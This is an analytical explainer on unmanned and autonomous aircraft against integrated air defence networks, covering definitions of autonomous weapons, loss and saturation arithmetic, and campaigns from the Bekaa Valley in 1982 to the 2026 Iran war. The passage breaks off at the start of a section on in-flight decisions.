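# Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Against Integrated Air Defences: The Military and Safety Questions

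## Air defence networks, unmanned aircraft and degrees of autonomy

An integrated air defence system links radars, command posts, missiles, guns and fighters so they can share information and divide up targets. Many states use such a network to protect their territory or the most valuable parts of it. An air force that wants to strike there has to fly through the defended area, attack from outside it or stop the network from working. Aircrews did this job for most of the history of air war, but unmanned aircraft now do a growing share of it, and some can continue a mission after losing contact with their operators. How much such an aircraft should do on its own is both a military and a safety question. It matters most for the engagement decision, the decision to use force against a particular target.

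### One aircraft, as the defender tracks it

Air & Space Forces Magazine divides the work of an air defence network into air surveillance, battle management and weapons control. It splits air surveillance into five steps: detect, initiate, identify, correlate and maintain.

Suppose an aircraft crosses the border. A surveillance radar detects it by sending out radio pulses and receiving an echo. Birds or rain can also return an echo, so the operators (or their software) wait until several echoes line up along a path that an aircraft could fly. Then they initiate a track, a running record of position, height, speed and heading. Next they try to identify the aircraft. A friendly military aircraft answers a coded radio query, and an airliner transmits its identity and has filed a flight plan. An aircraft that does neither may be hostile or may have a broken transponder, and the operators have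 to judge from its course and behaviour. If a second radar picks up the same aircraft, they have to correlate the two tracks, or the command post will count one aircraft as two. They then maintain the track as the aircraft turns, climbs or moves from one radar's coverage to another's.

Battle management is the stage at which the defender decides whether to fire, and with what. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, calculates where an incoming missile will land and may recommend holding fire to save interceptors if nothing of value is there (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*).

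If the decision is to fire, weapons control takes over. The chosen battery points its own fire-control radar at the target, launches a missile and guides it. People often confuse fire-control radars with surveillance radars, which look similar, but according to *Capacidades de un moderno sistema de defensa aéreo integrado* it would be unusual for a fire-control radar to do the surveillance for the whole network. The last stage is assessment, in which the operators check whether the target is still flying. If it is, they fire again or pass it to another battery.

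### What the links add

A battery that isn't linked to a network can fire only at what its own radar detects. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) is software and a network designed to let a radar in one place supply the track for the most suitable launcher, which may be many kilometres away. The Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* calls this "any sensor, best weapon". IBCS also recommends which weapon to use. The Army chose the system in 2010, but the contract for full-rate production came only in 2022, according to Shephard Media's *Battle management C2 systems are driving the next phase*.

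Links also let the defender arrange weapons in layers. Long-range missiles cover a wide area, shorter-range missiles and guns cover places inside it, and fighters go where the ground weapons do not reach. An aircraft that gets past one layer meets another, whose crew already has the aircraft's track.

In principle, a network can also keep working after losing a part. Lumistar's *What Exactly is an Integrated Air Defense System?*, a company explainer, lists this as a design feature of modern systems. Isler (2026) treats it as work still to be done and calls for dispersed networks that can survive attack. Isler, a retired US Air Force general, discloses a commercial interest, since he now works for Northrop Grumman, the main contractor for IBCS. Full integration among allies is also still partly an aspiration. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, describes a single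 shared sensor network across the Indo-Pacific as a proposal. Integration is therefore a matter of degree, and two countries with the same missiles may have very different defences.

Mobile missile batteries are harder for an attacker to locate than fixed ones. A radar reveals its position when it transmits, because a receiver elsewhere can pick up the signal and work out where it came from. A battery that keeps its radar off avoids this and can still follow the air battle through tracks from the rest of the network, so it loses less by staying silent than a battery on its own would. If the crew then moves the battery, a photograph taken that morning is out of date by the afternoon. The attacker knows that the battery exists but has to plan for it to be in any of several places. However, a crew that depends on its own radar to guide missiles cannot fire while that radar is off.

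### Five things an attacker may try to do

Writers on air war often treat several different aims as one. Penetration means flying into the defended area and surviving long enough to do the mission, which may leave the defences entirely intact. Suppression means stopping the defences from working for a time, for instance because the crews keep their radars off for fear of attack, and it succeeds even if every launcher survives. Destruction means wrecking the equipment for good. An attacker with long-range missiles may prefer stand-off attack, in which the launching aircraft stays outside the defended area and only the weapon goes in. The weapon must still penetrate the defences, but no crew is at risk.

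Saturation means sending more attackers at once than a defence can handle. A battery can guide only a limited number of missiles at a time and has only a limited number ready to fire, so if enough attackers arrive together, it cannot engage them all in time. Cheap unmanned aircraft are well suited to this tactic, which is one reason Isler wants interceptors that defenders can afford to buy in quantity.

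A single operation can mix all five. *Systems of Systems*, from the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, summarises the analyst Mattes's view that planners should think less about destroying individual missile batteries and more about disrupting, degrading or delaying the whole network. The aircraft's task also matters for autonomy, because an aircraft that only has to penetrate and take photographs needs no engagement decision, while one sent to destroy mobile batteries may have to find a target whose position nobody knew at take-off.

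### The aircraft

A remotely piloted aircraft is an unmanned aircraft that a person flies or directs over a radio link. The best-known armed example is the MQ-9 Reaper, which carries missiles and can fly for many hours. Such aircraft matured during wars against opponents with little air defence, and a capable defender can shoot them down. In June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down a US Navy version of the RQ-4A, a large high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, over the Persian Gulf. The Mitchell Institute's *What is a Modern Integrated Air Defense System?* opens with this incident.

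One-way attack drones fly to a target and destroy themselves on it, usually at coordinates set before launch. Russia has fired the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 at Ukraine in great numbers. A loitering munition also destroys itself, but first circles over an area until it or its operator finds something to attack. The American Switchblade 600 is one example. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, though operators still largely piloted them and gave up control only for the final dive.

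Collaborative combat aircraft, the newest kind of unmanned aircraft, are jet-powered, fly alongside crewed fighters and carry out tasks that the fighters' crews assign. General Atomics built one, the YFQ-42A, for the US Air Force.

None of these labels indicates who or what picks the target. A one-way attack drone with fixed coordinates does not choose a target in flight, however far it flies without a radio link. Either the operator or the software may choose a loitering munition's target, and two munitions that look identical may differ in this respect.

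### The American definitions

Most attempts to sort weapons by who picks the target start from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, calls the directive's definition the most commonly cited in a field with no universally accepted one.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Some of these systems are operator-supervised, which gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Other writers describe the human as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for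 supervised ones and "out of the loop" where nobody can intervene.

The semi-autonomous category covers more than its name suggests. Software may search for, identify and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, provided that the operator still decides which targets to attack. The category also includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch. For these, the directive relies on crews to fire so that the selected target is probably the only one in the seeker's field of view.

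The classification then depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and its glossary excludes a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of tank. Under this definition, it is fairly clear that an unmanned aircraft sent against one known radar at one known site is semi-autonomous, while the same aircraft sent to attack any radar of a given model within a given area is autonomous. In the second case, it remains autonomous even if a commander approved the area, hours and target type before take-off, which is known as prior authorisation.

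This is less clear for mobile batteries. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks. A missile battery that has moved since the operator selected it poses the same problem, because the weapon has to determine whether the launcher it finds is the one the operator selected.

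In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, but scholars writing in November were still using the 2023 text.

### Why autonomy belongs to functions

Whether an unmanned aircraft is "autonomous" depends on which of its tasks is meant. An aircraft might follow its route, avoid bad weather and land without help, while a person picks every target. Autonomous targeting may raise many more legal or ethical problems than autonomous navigation. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who built a dataset of 381 military systems with autonomous functions, concluded that treating autonomy as a general attribute of a system is "imprecise, if not meaningless". They add that the operator's control over a function can change during a mission.

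Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider autonomy at each step of the sequence air forces use for an attack: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A machine can do any of these steps alone, and the risk depends on which ones it does. They consider software that tracks a target a person has already identified far less troubling than software that finds the target and leaves a person to track it.

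How autonomously a drone operates depends as much on its orders and settings as on its engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Horowitz and Kahn, two former Pentagon advisers, conclude more generally in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is, and that the answer depends partly on how people choose to use it.

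Autonomy in air defence is decades old. Horowitz and Kahn point to the Patriot missile system and the US Navy's close-in guns, which have been in service since the 1980s and can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that most weapons able to select and attack targets by themselves were defensive. People supervised these weapons, which were meant to fire on their own only when there was no time for a human to respond. The directive still exempts supervised weapons from its special senior review if they protect bases and crewed platforms from "time-critical or saturation attacks".

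Allowing a ship's gun to fire automatically does not by itself justify allowing an attacking aircraft to do the same. The gun fires at objects coming towards the ship, and a sailor nearby can switch it off. An aircraft deep inside a defended area has to look for its targets among whatever else is on the ground, and nobody can stop it if its radio link is jammed.

### Where states and scholars disagree

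Lundgren and Wood divide the existing definitions into a "standard" and a "demanding" view. The standard view is roughly the American one. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share it, so the Pentagon and some of its critics agree on the core wording. Lundgren and Wood argue that this view covers too much. It includes landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar signals), and read literally it would also include a combat dog.

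Stricter definitions of autonomy require something closer to understanding. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Hardly anyone could have had such weapons under that definition. Britain has since softened the wording.

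In 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard defined an autonomous weapon as one that can change its own internal states and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so the definition itself settles the legal question. That is a good objection to weapons that rewrite their own rules in flight, but it is weaker against Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, because rule-changing is optional there and any guidance computer changes its internal states.

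Lundgren and Wood propose a simple base definition, for machines that "can identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input", to which users add terms for the level of autonomy, the functions concerned and whether the targets are people or equipment. This suits unmanned aircraft, which may navigate and search alone but still need a person's approval to attack. It will not end the political dispute, because states disagree about which of those additions should decide what the rules cover.

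That dispute moved forward on 4 September 2026, when a United Nations group of government experts agreed by consensus on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers weapons, together with their associated technology, that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. Delegations had spent months debating single words. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records a controversy in 2025 over "identify". Some delegations feared that including this verb would narrow the scope, because a weapon must perform every listed action alone to be covered.

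According to a United Nations machine transcript, the group's chair said in one session that the test is what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. Lundgren and Wood would instead call a weapon lethal only if its makers designed it to be. The difference is large for a weapon that hunts radars. Its makers can truthfully say that it targets equipment, but radars have crews, and under the chair's test the weapon is lethal if it can kill them. The chair's reading and the American directive both treat a weapon as autonomous even if it can choose only among targets of an approved type.

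In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the draft wording "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text is only descriptive. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari sees a difficulty in the agreed phrase "operating together", which replaced an earlier requirement that the parts be functionally integrated. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may attack it. These roles can change from one hour to the next, so it is not always possible to settle in advance which combination is the "weapon system". A crewed fighter with several collaborative combat aircraft, taking target positions from a satellite, would be such a combination.

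## Getting through: the arithmetic of losses and the record in war

Air forces send unmanned aircraft into defended airspace mainly because they can accept losing them. Losses depend on how far away the defender detects the aircraft, how often it can fire at each one and how many arrive together. Textbook formulas cover these factors, but their assumptions often fail in war. The campaigns from 1982 to 2026 are a better guide to what unmanned aircraft can do and how much of it they do without human involvement.

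### Detection range

A radar pulse spreads out as it travels, so the energy that reaches an aircraft falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return, so its strength at the radar is proportional to σ/R⁴, where R is the distance and σ, the radar cross-section, measures how strongly the aircraft reflects the pulse. A radar needs a minimum echo strength to detect an aircraft, so its maximum range is proportional to the fourth root of σ.

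Suppose a radar can detect a fighter at 200 kilometres. It will detect an unmanned aircraft with one-sixteenth of the fighter's reflection at 100 kilometres, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Cutting the range to 20 kilometres would require a reflection one ten-thousandth of the fighter's. Small reductions make little difference, since the radar would still detect an aircraft with half the fighter's reflection at about 168 kilometres.

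A low radar reflection also helps less if the aircraft is slow, because the defender has more time to respond after detecting it. A fighter detected at 200 kilometres and flying at 800 kilometres an hour arrives in 15 minutes. A propeller-driven drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes 30 minutes to arrive, even if it is detected at only 100 kilometres.

The formula assumes one radar with a clear line of sight and an aircraft that reflects equally in all directions. Real aircraft reflect much more from some sides than from others, and a network of radars views them from several sides at once. The formula also does not apply to sensors that detect heat or visible light. Iran has missiles with such sensors, which emit no radar signal that would warn the target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*, missiles of this kind were particularly effective against American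 Reapers over Yemen in 2025. The problem already existed in the 1991 Gulf War. Task & Purpose's *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority* notes that two-thirds of the US Air Force aircraft that Iraq shot down in that war were flying below 12,000 feet, within reach of guns and heat-seeking missiles.

### Repeated engagements

If a defender has a probability p of destroying an aircraft each time it engages, the aircraft survives n engagements with probability (1−p)ⁿ. At 20% per engagement, the chance of surviving three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and the chance of surviving ten is about 11%.

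The same formula applies to a campaign. An aircraft that has a 2% risk of being lost on each mission has only a 36% chance of completing 50 missions. Air forces therefore regard loss rates of a few per cent as serious, even though an aircraft will probably survive any single flight.

The calculation treats the engagements as independent, which they seldom are. Suppose half the aircraft always meet a capable battery that destroys them 40% of the time, and the other half always meet one that never hits anything. The average risk per engagement is still 20%, but after three engagements about 61% of the aircraft survive instead of 51%, because the losses all fall on the same half. A planner who knows only the average can therefore misjudge survival by a wide margin, and crews who face the capable battery will suffer much heavier losses than the average.

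The formula also uses the same p for every aircraft. In practice, p rises once the defender has worked out how to hit that type of aircraft, and it falls for later aircraft if an earlier one destroys the battery's radar.

This arithmetic is the same whether or not a pilot is on board, but losing a crewed aircraft can lead to further losses during the effort to rescue its crew. This happened in the American war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, which the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury. In early April Iran brought down an F-15E, a two-seat fighter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a tally for the US Congress, US forces then deliberately destroyed two of their own MC-130J special operations aircraft that had supported the search for the crew, and four of their own light helicopters during rescue operations.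 A rescue helicopter also came back damaged. The loss of a Reaper requires no such search because its crew is in a ground station.

### Saturation

Suppose 100 drones arrive together and the defenders can engage 70 of them in time. At least 30 get through, and more do if some engagements fail. If four engagements in five succeed, the defenders destroy 56 drones and 44 get through. Every drone beyond the 70 they can engage gets through, so sending 120 instead of 100 raises the minimum from 30 to 50.

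This calculation holds only if all the drones arrive before the defenders can reload. If the same 100 drones arrive over a whole night, the defenders may be able to engage them all. The calculation also treats every drone as equally important. Defenders who can tell which drones are heading for something valuable can save their 70 shots for those, and the 30 that get through may do little harm.

Iran tested the defences of its Gulf neighbours in 2026, launching more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Some Gulf states reported intercepting 80 to 90% of the drones and missiles fired at them. CSIS notes that nobody in the US government had verified those rates, though they match the best that Ukraine has achieved.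 Even at those rates, 100 to 200 of every 1,000 drones get through, and some of those that did damaged Gulf energy facilities.

### The exchange of cost

The attacker in the saturation example spends $5 million if each drone costs $50,000. If the defenders fire one $1 million missile at each of 70 drones, they spend $70 million and still take 30 hits. Comparisons like this explain much of the enthusiasm for cheap drones, but they can mislead in several ways.

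A defender can use cheaper weapons than its most expensive missile against drones. CSIS reports that the Gulf states generally kept their Patriots for ballistic and cruise missiles and went after drones with helicopters, aeroplanes and short-range ground weapons. In the example, using $10,000 interceptors would reduce the defenders' bill to $700,000, well below the attacker's. The comparison also leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit. Firing a $1 million missile to save a $50 million radar is worth the money, whatever the drone cost.

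The supply of interceptors may be a tighter limit than money. Despite their wealth, the Gulf states were reportedly running low on interceptors within three weeks, and CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* lists exhausted air defences among the effects that Iran's drones could have. The United States can build at most 96 interceptors a year for THAAD, its high-altitude defence against ballistic missiles, and each takes almost three years to make, according to *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026), a *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Pentagon wants almost 2,600 of them over five years, but building that many would take 27 years at the current rate.

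For the attacker, the useful figure is the cost of each successful attack. A $20 million aircraft that survives 95% of its missions costs an average of $1 million per mission in losses. A one-way attack drone is lost every time, but if it costs $50,000 and three in ten arrive, each arrival costs about $167,000. But the reusable aircraft can look for targets, wait, attack several in one flight and report what happened.

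Real prices show a similar gap. The Washington Times (2026) puts LUCAS, the American one-way attack drone, at about $35,000 and a Tomahawk cruise missile at $2 million. CSIS puts the Tomahawk at around $3.5 million. At these prices, one Tomahawk costs the same as 57 to 100 LUCAS drones, though it is much faster and carries a far larger warhead.

Crewed aircraft can also become cheap to use once air defences have been suppressed. CSIS found that American forces began the Iran war with expensive long-range missiles and later switched to guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each, because aircraft could by then fly over much of the country with few limitations. An air force that can suppress the defences may therefore save more money that way than by buying cheap drones to fly through them.

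### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

Egyptian and Syrian missiles shot down many Israeli aircraft in the 1973 war, and Israel spent much of the following decade preparing to counter such missiles. On 9 June 1982 it attacked the Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley and, by most accounts, destroyed 17 of the 19 on the first day.

Small remotely piloted aircraft had watched the batteries beforehand and sent television pictures back to their operators, and unmanned decoys gave the Syrian radars false targets to track. None of these aircraft chose a target. Crewed aircraft destroyed the batteries, while others jammed Syrian radars and communications. Ground artillery also took part. The operation depended on fighter crews, long intelligence work, and the Syrian batteries having stayed in known positions.

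### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Thirty-eight years later, Azerbaijan used unmanned aircraft to destroy air defences as well. In its autumn war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, it flew the Turkish TB2, an armed remotely piloted aircraft, and the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition. Videos of these weapons hitting Armenian air defences spread quickly online. The targets included parts of the S-300, a long-range Russian missile system, according to *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. The institute calls the videos "more revelatory than innovative", since Israel and later the United States had used drones to find air defence sites from the 1970s on.

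This is the best case on record for unmanned aircraft as the main weapon against air defences, because Azerbaijan risked few crewed aircraft over the front. It is limited as evidence, though, because most of the Armenian systems were poorly integrated Soviet designs several decades old. The record also comes largely from Azerbaijani footage, and Azerbaijan had no reason to publish its failed flights.

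People made most of the engagement decisions that can be reconstructed. A TB2 crew on the ground watched the video, picked the target and released the weapon. A Harop can also send video to an operator, who may choose the target or call off the dive. Azerbaijani infantry, rather than drones, ended the war by taking the hilltop town of Shusha, after which Armenia agreed to a ceasefire within days.

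### Ukraine, 2022

Russia used few unmanned aircraft at first in its 2022 attempt to defeat Ukraine's air defences, but the attempt shows what any attacker must do well. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* compares the first two weeks of the invasion with Israel's 12-day campaign against Iran in June 2025.

In the first week of its invasion of Ukraine, Russia fired more than 200 short-range ballistic missiles. It flew about 140 sorties a day and attacked more than 100 air defence targets in 72 hours. In the first few days it struck over three-quarters of Ukraine's air defence sites. This worked for a short time, and Russian aircraft flew up to 300 kilometres into the country.

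Russia's opening strikes suppressed much more of Ukraine's air defences than they destroyed. Ukraine, which had American warnings, moved its mobile batteries in the last hours before the attack and saved about 90% of them. Many Russian missiles hit places the batteries had left that day, and some hit places they had left years earlier. Russian planners drew up their target lists once every 24 hours, far too slowly for launchers that could move between lists. They also seem to have assumed that every strike had succeeded, so they did not strike again at batteries that had only gone quiet. Ukraine had partly rebuilt its network by the ninth day, and by early April Russian pilots had largely stopped trying to enter the airspace it covered.

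A drone with fixed coordinates would have hit the same empty fields. Cheaper drones, or more of them, do not help if the battery has moved. The attacker needs either fresh information that reaches the weapon in time or a weapon that can search for the target on its own. The need for such a weapon is the main military argument for letting an unmanned aircraft choose its target, but Russia's trouble in 2022 was mostly a lack of timely information. Its staff work was slow, it had few reconnaissance aircraft and it checked the results of its strikes badly. It later used the Orlan-10, a small reconnaissance drone, to help find batteries, but by then the Ukrainian defences had recovered.

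The same weeks also showed how poorly a defence can do against a slow drone when its crews are badly coordinated. Ukraine's TB2s struck Russian ground forces that CSIS judged should have shot them down easily. Russian crews had trouble telling friend from enemy and repeatedly shot down Russian aircraft.

### Iran, June 2025

Israel took less than four days to gain air superiority over Iran, nearly 1,000 miles from its closest air base, and lost no crewed aircraft. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had hidden drones and missiles inside Iran and used them on 13 June to attack air defences from close range. CSIS regards this as the most important new element in either campaign, since long-range batteries are poorly suited to stopping small weapons launched nearby. It expects other states to try something similar, as Ukraine did against Russia in Operation Spider's Web.

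People spent many months smuggling these drones in and hiding them, so the drones never had to cross the defended area. This kept n in the survival formula small, although p was not low.

CSIS does not explain how the drones found their targets or who controlled them in flight. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that secret preparation and small unmanned weapons are valuable, but it provides almost no evidence about autonomy. CSIS predicts that as artificial intelligence advances, such operations will need fewer people and so be harder for counterintelligence to detect.

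Many other factors contributed to the result. Israeli intelligence had been watching a detailed list of Iranian targets since November 2024. The opening strikes killed the commanders of the force that ran Iran's strategic air defences, which probably left a centralised organisation with nobody to make the main decisions. Over the next 24 hours Israel flew nearly 200 crewed and unmanned sorties against 100 targets. Its pilots had trained against the S-300 since 2007.

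Iran was also the easier opponent. Its defences were a poorly integrated mixture of Iranian, Soviet and Russian equipment, and its fighters predated the 1979 revolution and stayed out of the battle. Andrew Curtis, a retired British air commodore, told Middle East Eye that comparing the two wars was "apples-to-oranges", partly because Ukraine still had 55 working fighters when Russia invaded. CSIS grants that the circumstances were vastly different, but adds that Ukraine's scattered batteries might have fared worse against the large, mixed formations that Israel flew. The number of aircraft does not explain the difference in outcome, since Russia used about 350 combat aircraft in its invasion and Israel had about 240.

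### The opening of the 2026 war

The unmanned aircraft that flew over Iran in 2026 faced an air defence network that had already taken heavy damage by February. Israel had destroyed the radar of one of Iran's four S-300 systems in 2024, and the 2025 campaign had wrecked much of the better equipment that remained.

They did not go in first or alone, either. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the operation at a briefing on 2 March, transcribed in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. He said the cyber and space commands acted first, "disrupting and degrading and blinding" Iran's ability to see and communicate. More than 100 aircraft followed in a single wave, including fighters, bombers, jamming aircraft, tankers and some unmanned aircraft. Navy ships fired Tomahawk missiles. Caine said that American forces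 struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had local air superiority by the 57th hour.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Iran Exposed a New Reality for U.S. Air Power*, takes a similar view. It puts the time at less than 100 hours but stresses the "massive, multi-layered effort" required. Cyber operators, intelligence staff and aircrews did most of the early work, as in 2025, and unmanned aircraft did a larger share once the defences began to fail.

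When a ceasefire began in April, Caine claimed that American forces had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defence systems and struck more than 1,500 air defence targets. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that Iran no longer had any comprehensive air defence. Both statements appear in the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026), and no outside body has confirmed the percentage. But some Iranian missiles survived, including some that needed no network. Iran had shot down the F-15E only days before the ceasefire, and it shot down more American aircraft after strikes resumed.

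Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Task & Purpose that Iran's strategy was "air denial". A state that follows this strategy tries to inflict losses on any force that seeks control of the air, instead of seeking control itself. A few surviving launchers may be enough to do this.

### Reapers against air defences

The MQ-9 Reaper did more in this war than any other unmanned aircraft, though many in the Air Force had wanted to retire it because they thought it too slow and too easy to see. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, told Congress in May that no other aircraft came close to the Reaper's number of strikes on Iran. During the heaviest fighting, about a dozen Reapers were over the country at any time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*. They concentrated on targets that appeared after take-off, such as mobile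 launchers. American forces struck roughly 13,000 targets before the ceasefire, including more than 4,000 of this kind, though Caine did not say how many of those Reapers hit.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute examined more than 35 strike videos released by US Central Command, which ran the campaign, for evidence of what the drones did to air defences. It identified at least three destroyed radars, several gun positions, and missile launchers ranging from old Soviet designs to probable Khordad-15s, which are among the most modern that Iran makes. Two clips showed attacks on vehicles built to jam radars and interfere with drones. In a typical clip, a drone follows the target and marks it with a laser until a guided weapon hits.

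The videos show that drones could find and mark such targets, but not how often they succeeded, because Central Command chose which clips to publish and had no reason to include misses. The institute also had to infer from the speed and quality of the footage that most of it came from drones. In some clips, a crewed fighter working with the drone probably dropped the bomb. The institute attributes the drones' freedom to fly deep inside Iran to the air superiority that other forces had won.

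People flew the Reapers by remote control throughout and decided what to attack, so the most successful unmanned campaign against air defences so far depended on a working radio link. The campaign is good evidence for taking the pilot out of the aircraft. It supports letting the aircraft make the engagement decision only by showing what an air force would lose if an enemy could cut the link.

### Counting the losses

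Published counts of Reaper losses rose quickly. CBS News reported 11 on 9 March, and a week later officials told ABC News of more than a dozen. The Congressional Research Service's report of 13 May listed 42 American aircraft of all kinds as lost or damaged, according to Air Force Times (2026), and about 24 of these were Reapers, according to The EurAsian Times (2026). That count was probably already out of date, since Air & Space Forces Magazine reported nearly 30 later the same month. In August three officials told the *Washington Post* that the figure was at least 45, about a quarter of the 185 or so that the Air Force and Marine Corps had before the war.

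The research service's October update lists 81 aircraft, of which 49 are unmanned, including 45 Reapers. The Reaper count does not confirm the August figure, because both come from the same newspaper report. The total also includes aircraft that returned to service, such as eight F-15s lightly damaged in an attack on their base.

Iran did not shoot down all 45 aircraft, although Task & Purpose reports that it did. Some were on the ground when Iranian missiles hit their bases, and one was in a hangar in Jordan. A fourth official told the *Post* that others crashed after their communications link failed. The Jerusalem Post reports that in July a defence official put the number Iran had brought down at roughly 30. Only that figure bears on how well a Reaper survives in defended airspace. The losses on the ground are a reason to build better shelters, and the crashes after link failures might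 be a reason to automate more of the flying.

If a dozen Reapers had been over Iran around the clock for all 40 days of the main campaign, they would have flown about 480 aircraft-days, and 30 losses would be very roughly 6 for every 100 aircraft-days. At that rate, an aircraft that flew every day would have about a 16% chance of lasting a month. The true rate could be well above or below that, because some of the 30 were lost on the ground or after the ceasefire, and the military has declined to publish how much the Reapers flew.

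No air force would accept such a rate for crewed aircraft over a long campaign, but crewed aircraft might not have done better in the same job. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general who flew both F-16s and Reapers, pointed out that nobody outside the military knows how often each type flew within range of Iranian missiles. He said that any aircraft circling over an area to look for mobile launchers is vulnerable, and that he would much rather it were unmanned.

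The cost of the losses depends on the price used for each aircraft. The Air Force paid about $16 million each for its last Reapers, and at that price 45 are worth $720 million. The *Post* puts the price at $30 million to $50 million each, depending on sensors and weapons, and the total at more than $1.3 billion. The manufacturer no longer makes the model and had fewer than ten left to sell in May. The Reaper's larger successor costs around $30 million.

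The Foreign Policy Research Institute judged in April that the exchange still favoured the United States, given the Iranian missiles that the drones had helped destroy. It based this on a figure of up to 11 lost drones. Four times as many have now been lost, so the exchange needs to be recalculated, but neither side has published the necessary list of destroyed targets.

The Reapers had shown the same weakness before. In the years before the war, the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, shot down at least a dozen of them, although their air defences were much smaller and more loosely organised than Iran's.

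### The first use of LUCAS

On the opening day of the war, the United States also used a long-range one-way attack drone in combat for the first time. The drone, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), is an American copy of the Iranian Shahed. DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones 'remain ready'* reports that Central Command would not disclose how many it had fired. The command used LUCAS again on the night of 6 April and once more withheld the number, launch sites and types of target, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander says 'hundreds' of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war* (2026).

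Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, called the drones "indispensable" when The War Zone asked him how effective they had been. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check without figures for launches, arrivals and hits. It is not publicly known whether LUCAS attacked any air defences. Brett Velicovich, a former Army intelligence soldier who now runs a drone company, thought the likely targets were weapons factories and other strategic sites. The same strikes also used large numbers of Tomahawks. When Defense One (2026) asked an official about reports of 21, the official said the true figure was "way more than" that.

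Accounts of how LUCAS is controlled differ. Defence Industry Europe's *Historic first* describes the Shahed family, on which LUCAS is based, as relatively simple drones with a pre-programmed flight path. The Washington Times reports that LUCAS uses artificial intelligence, can finish its route under jamming and can carry out a lethal strike without human oversight. Lauren Kahn, who helped write the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, told the paper that LUCAS "is not an autonomous weapon system", though some of its functions are autonomous.

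These accounts can all be true. If a drone loses its link and flies on to coordinates that a person chose before launch, it finishes its flight without oversight but still attacks the target it was given. The directive would class it as semi-autonomous. That classification would change if the software could pick a different target on arrival or search an area for one. Cantwell doubts that LUCAS can do much of this yet. He thinks neither it nor the first collaborative combat aircraft carries the sensors to "find, fix, and run through the entire kill chain by themselves".

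The Pentagon has not publicly clarified how LUCAS uses artificial intelligence. When senators pressed Major General Steve Marks, who directs the military's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about this at a Senate hearing in March, he said he would have to answer in a classified setting. Senator Mark Kelly said at the hearing that "we need a clear answer on this" before the military buys such weapons in large numbers.

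## The decisions made in flight and which of them machines take

When senators asked how LUCAS uses artificial intelligence, they were asking about several decisions. A mission against air defences involves at least eight, and software can take some of them while people keep the rest. The X-45A, an experimental aircraft built by Boeing, flew a mission involving nearly all of these decisions against simulated missile sites on an American test range in 2005. A pilot on the ground authorised the attack.

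The decisions usually come in this order, although an aircraft returns to the earlier ones whenever something changes.

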